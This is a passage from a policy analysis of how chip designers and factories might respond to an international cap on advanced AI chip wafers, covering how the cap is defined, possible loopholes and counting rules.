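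Flexibility would be worth even more under a cap. If a new algorithm made 30,000 wafers' worth of chips nearly useless, replacing them would take 30% of a year's allocation. Companies could reduce this risk by using specialised chips for part of their work and GPUs for the rest. For example, Google said in April 2026 that it would offer Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems alongside its own TPUs, according to Burke. A chip specialised for matrix multiplication, like the TPU, is also less risky than one built for a particular neural network.

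Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. This happened even though Huawei had first released its AI software years earlier, in 2018. But Epoch AI also argues that scarce compute gives Chinese developers a strong reason to improve that software. A wafer cap would create a similar incentive elsewhere, and AI systems that write chip software could make it easier to switch chips.

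Chip design is slow, so designers could respond only in limited ways during the first two years of a cap. Chips already in development, including Rubin, the 8t and Trainium4, would arrive anyway. A cap expected to last only a year or two would probably change little beyond allocations, number formats and power limits. If the agreement also banned research into more efficient chips, as the treaty drafts propose, most of the later redesigns would be illegal.

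### How the wording of the cap would affect the response

The scenario caps only N5 and newer wafers, which would give AMD a large advantage because the MI355X's base dies use N6. If all 40,000 N3 wafers went to the MI355X, total BF16 compute would reach 8.6 million PFLOP/s, 56% more than today's mix. The base dies would require about 108,000 uncapped N6 wafers (calculated). Each N3 wafer would supply 57 packages instead of Rubin's 19, so a shortage of HBM would probably stop the shift well before all the N3 wafers went to the MI355X. Counting the N6 wafers would remove AMD's advantage, since the MI355X would provide only 39 PFLOP/s per wafer.

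Other definitions would lead to different designs:

| Wafers that count | Likely response |
|---|---|
| N5 and newer | Move cache and I/O to N6 |
| Every logic wafer used in an AI chip | Shrink or remove base dies |
| Wafers for chips that use HBM | Use ordinary memory or large on-chip memory |
| Wafers for the main processor only | Move circuits into memory base dies or switch chips |
| All wafers, weighted by process | Improve the design, with less reason to change process |

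A test based on HBM would already miss important chips. Epoch AI cites a report that Huawei plans to make 750,000 Ascend 950s without HBM in 2026. The treaty draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says in its notes that chip designs will change and describes its criteria as a snapshot.

US export rules offer another possible test. Since 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security has told factories to look more closely at orders for products with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. The transistor threshold would miss AMD's small compute dies if it were applied to each die separately, because a 110 square mm die holds fewer than 25 billion transistors even at N3P's maximum density (calculated). The US performance tests avoid this problem by adding up all the chips on a circuit board, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A wafer cap would need a similar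 rule, so that whether a wafer counted depended on the finished product.

Inspectors would still depend on what designers told them. CSET notes that factories can't screen incoming design files for performance or density and rely mainly on customers for that information. An exemption for gaming chips would be especially risky, since buyers could put those chips in data centres.

Memory base dies could become a larger loophole. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC makes HBM4 base dies on either an older 12 nm process or N5, and that custom versions will use N3P. At Epoch AI's standard size for a memory stack, eight base dies cover about 970 square mm, or 60% of the area of Rubin's two compute dies (calculated). If a cap exempted all memory components, designers could put more and more logic in the base dies. Counting every N5 and N3 wafer, including those for memory, would close the loophole.

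Regulators would also have to decide when to count a wafer. If they counted only the wafers a factory shipped, the factory could discard its worst wafers and replace them without using more of its allocation. Counting wafers when production starts would prevent this and reward better yields. It would also settle how to treat stacked logic, because a factory that bonds two wafers together before inspectors count them could get two layers of circuits from one wafer's allowance.

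Weighting wafers by process would reduce the incentive to move to newer processes. If an N3 wafer counted as 1.8 N5 wafers against the allowance, a designer would gain nothing from the expected process improvement but would still gain from a better design. To limit total compute, regulators would also have to lower the cap as designs improved. In 2025, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP proposed a similar annual adjustment to export thresholds, based on intelligence assessments of China's chips. If regulators based the adjustment on the industry average, each designer would still have a reason to improve, because it would keep most of the benefit of its own progress. Adjusting each company's cap for its own progress would remove most of that reason, and with it most of the pressure to specialise.
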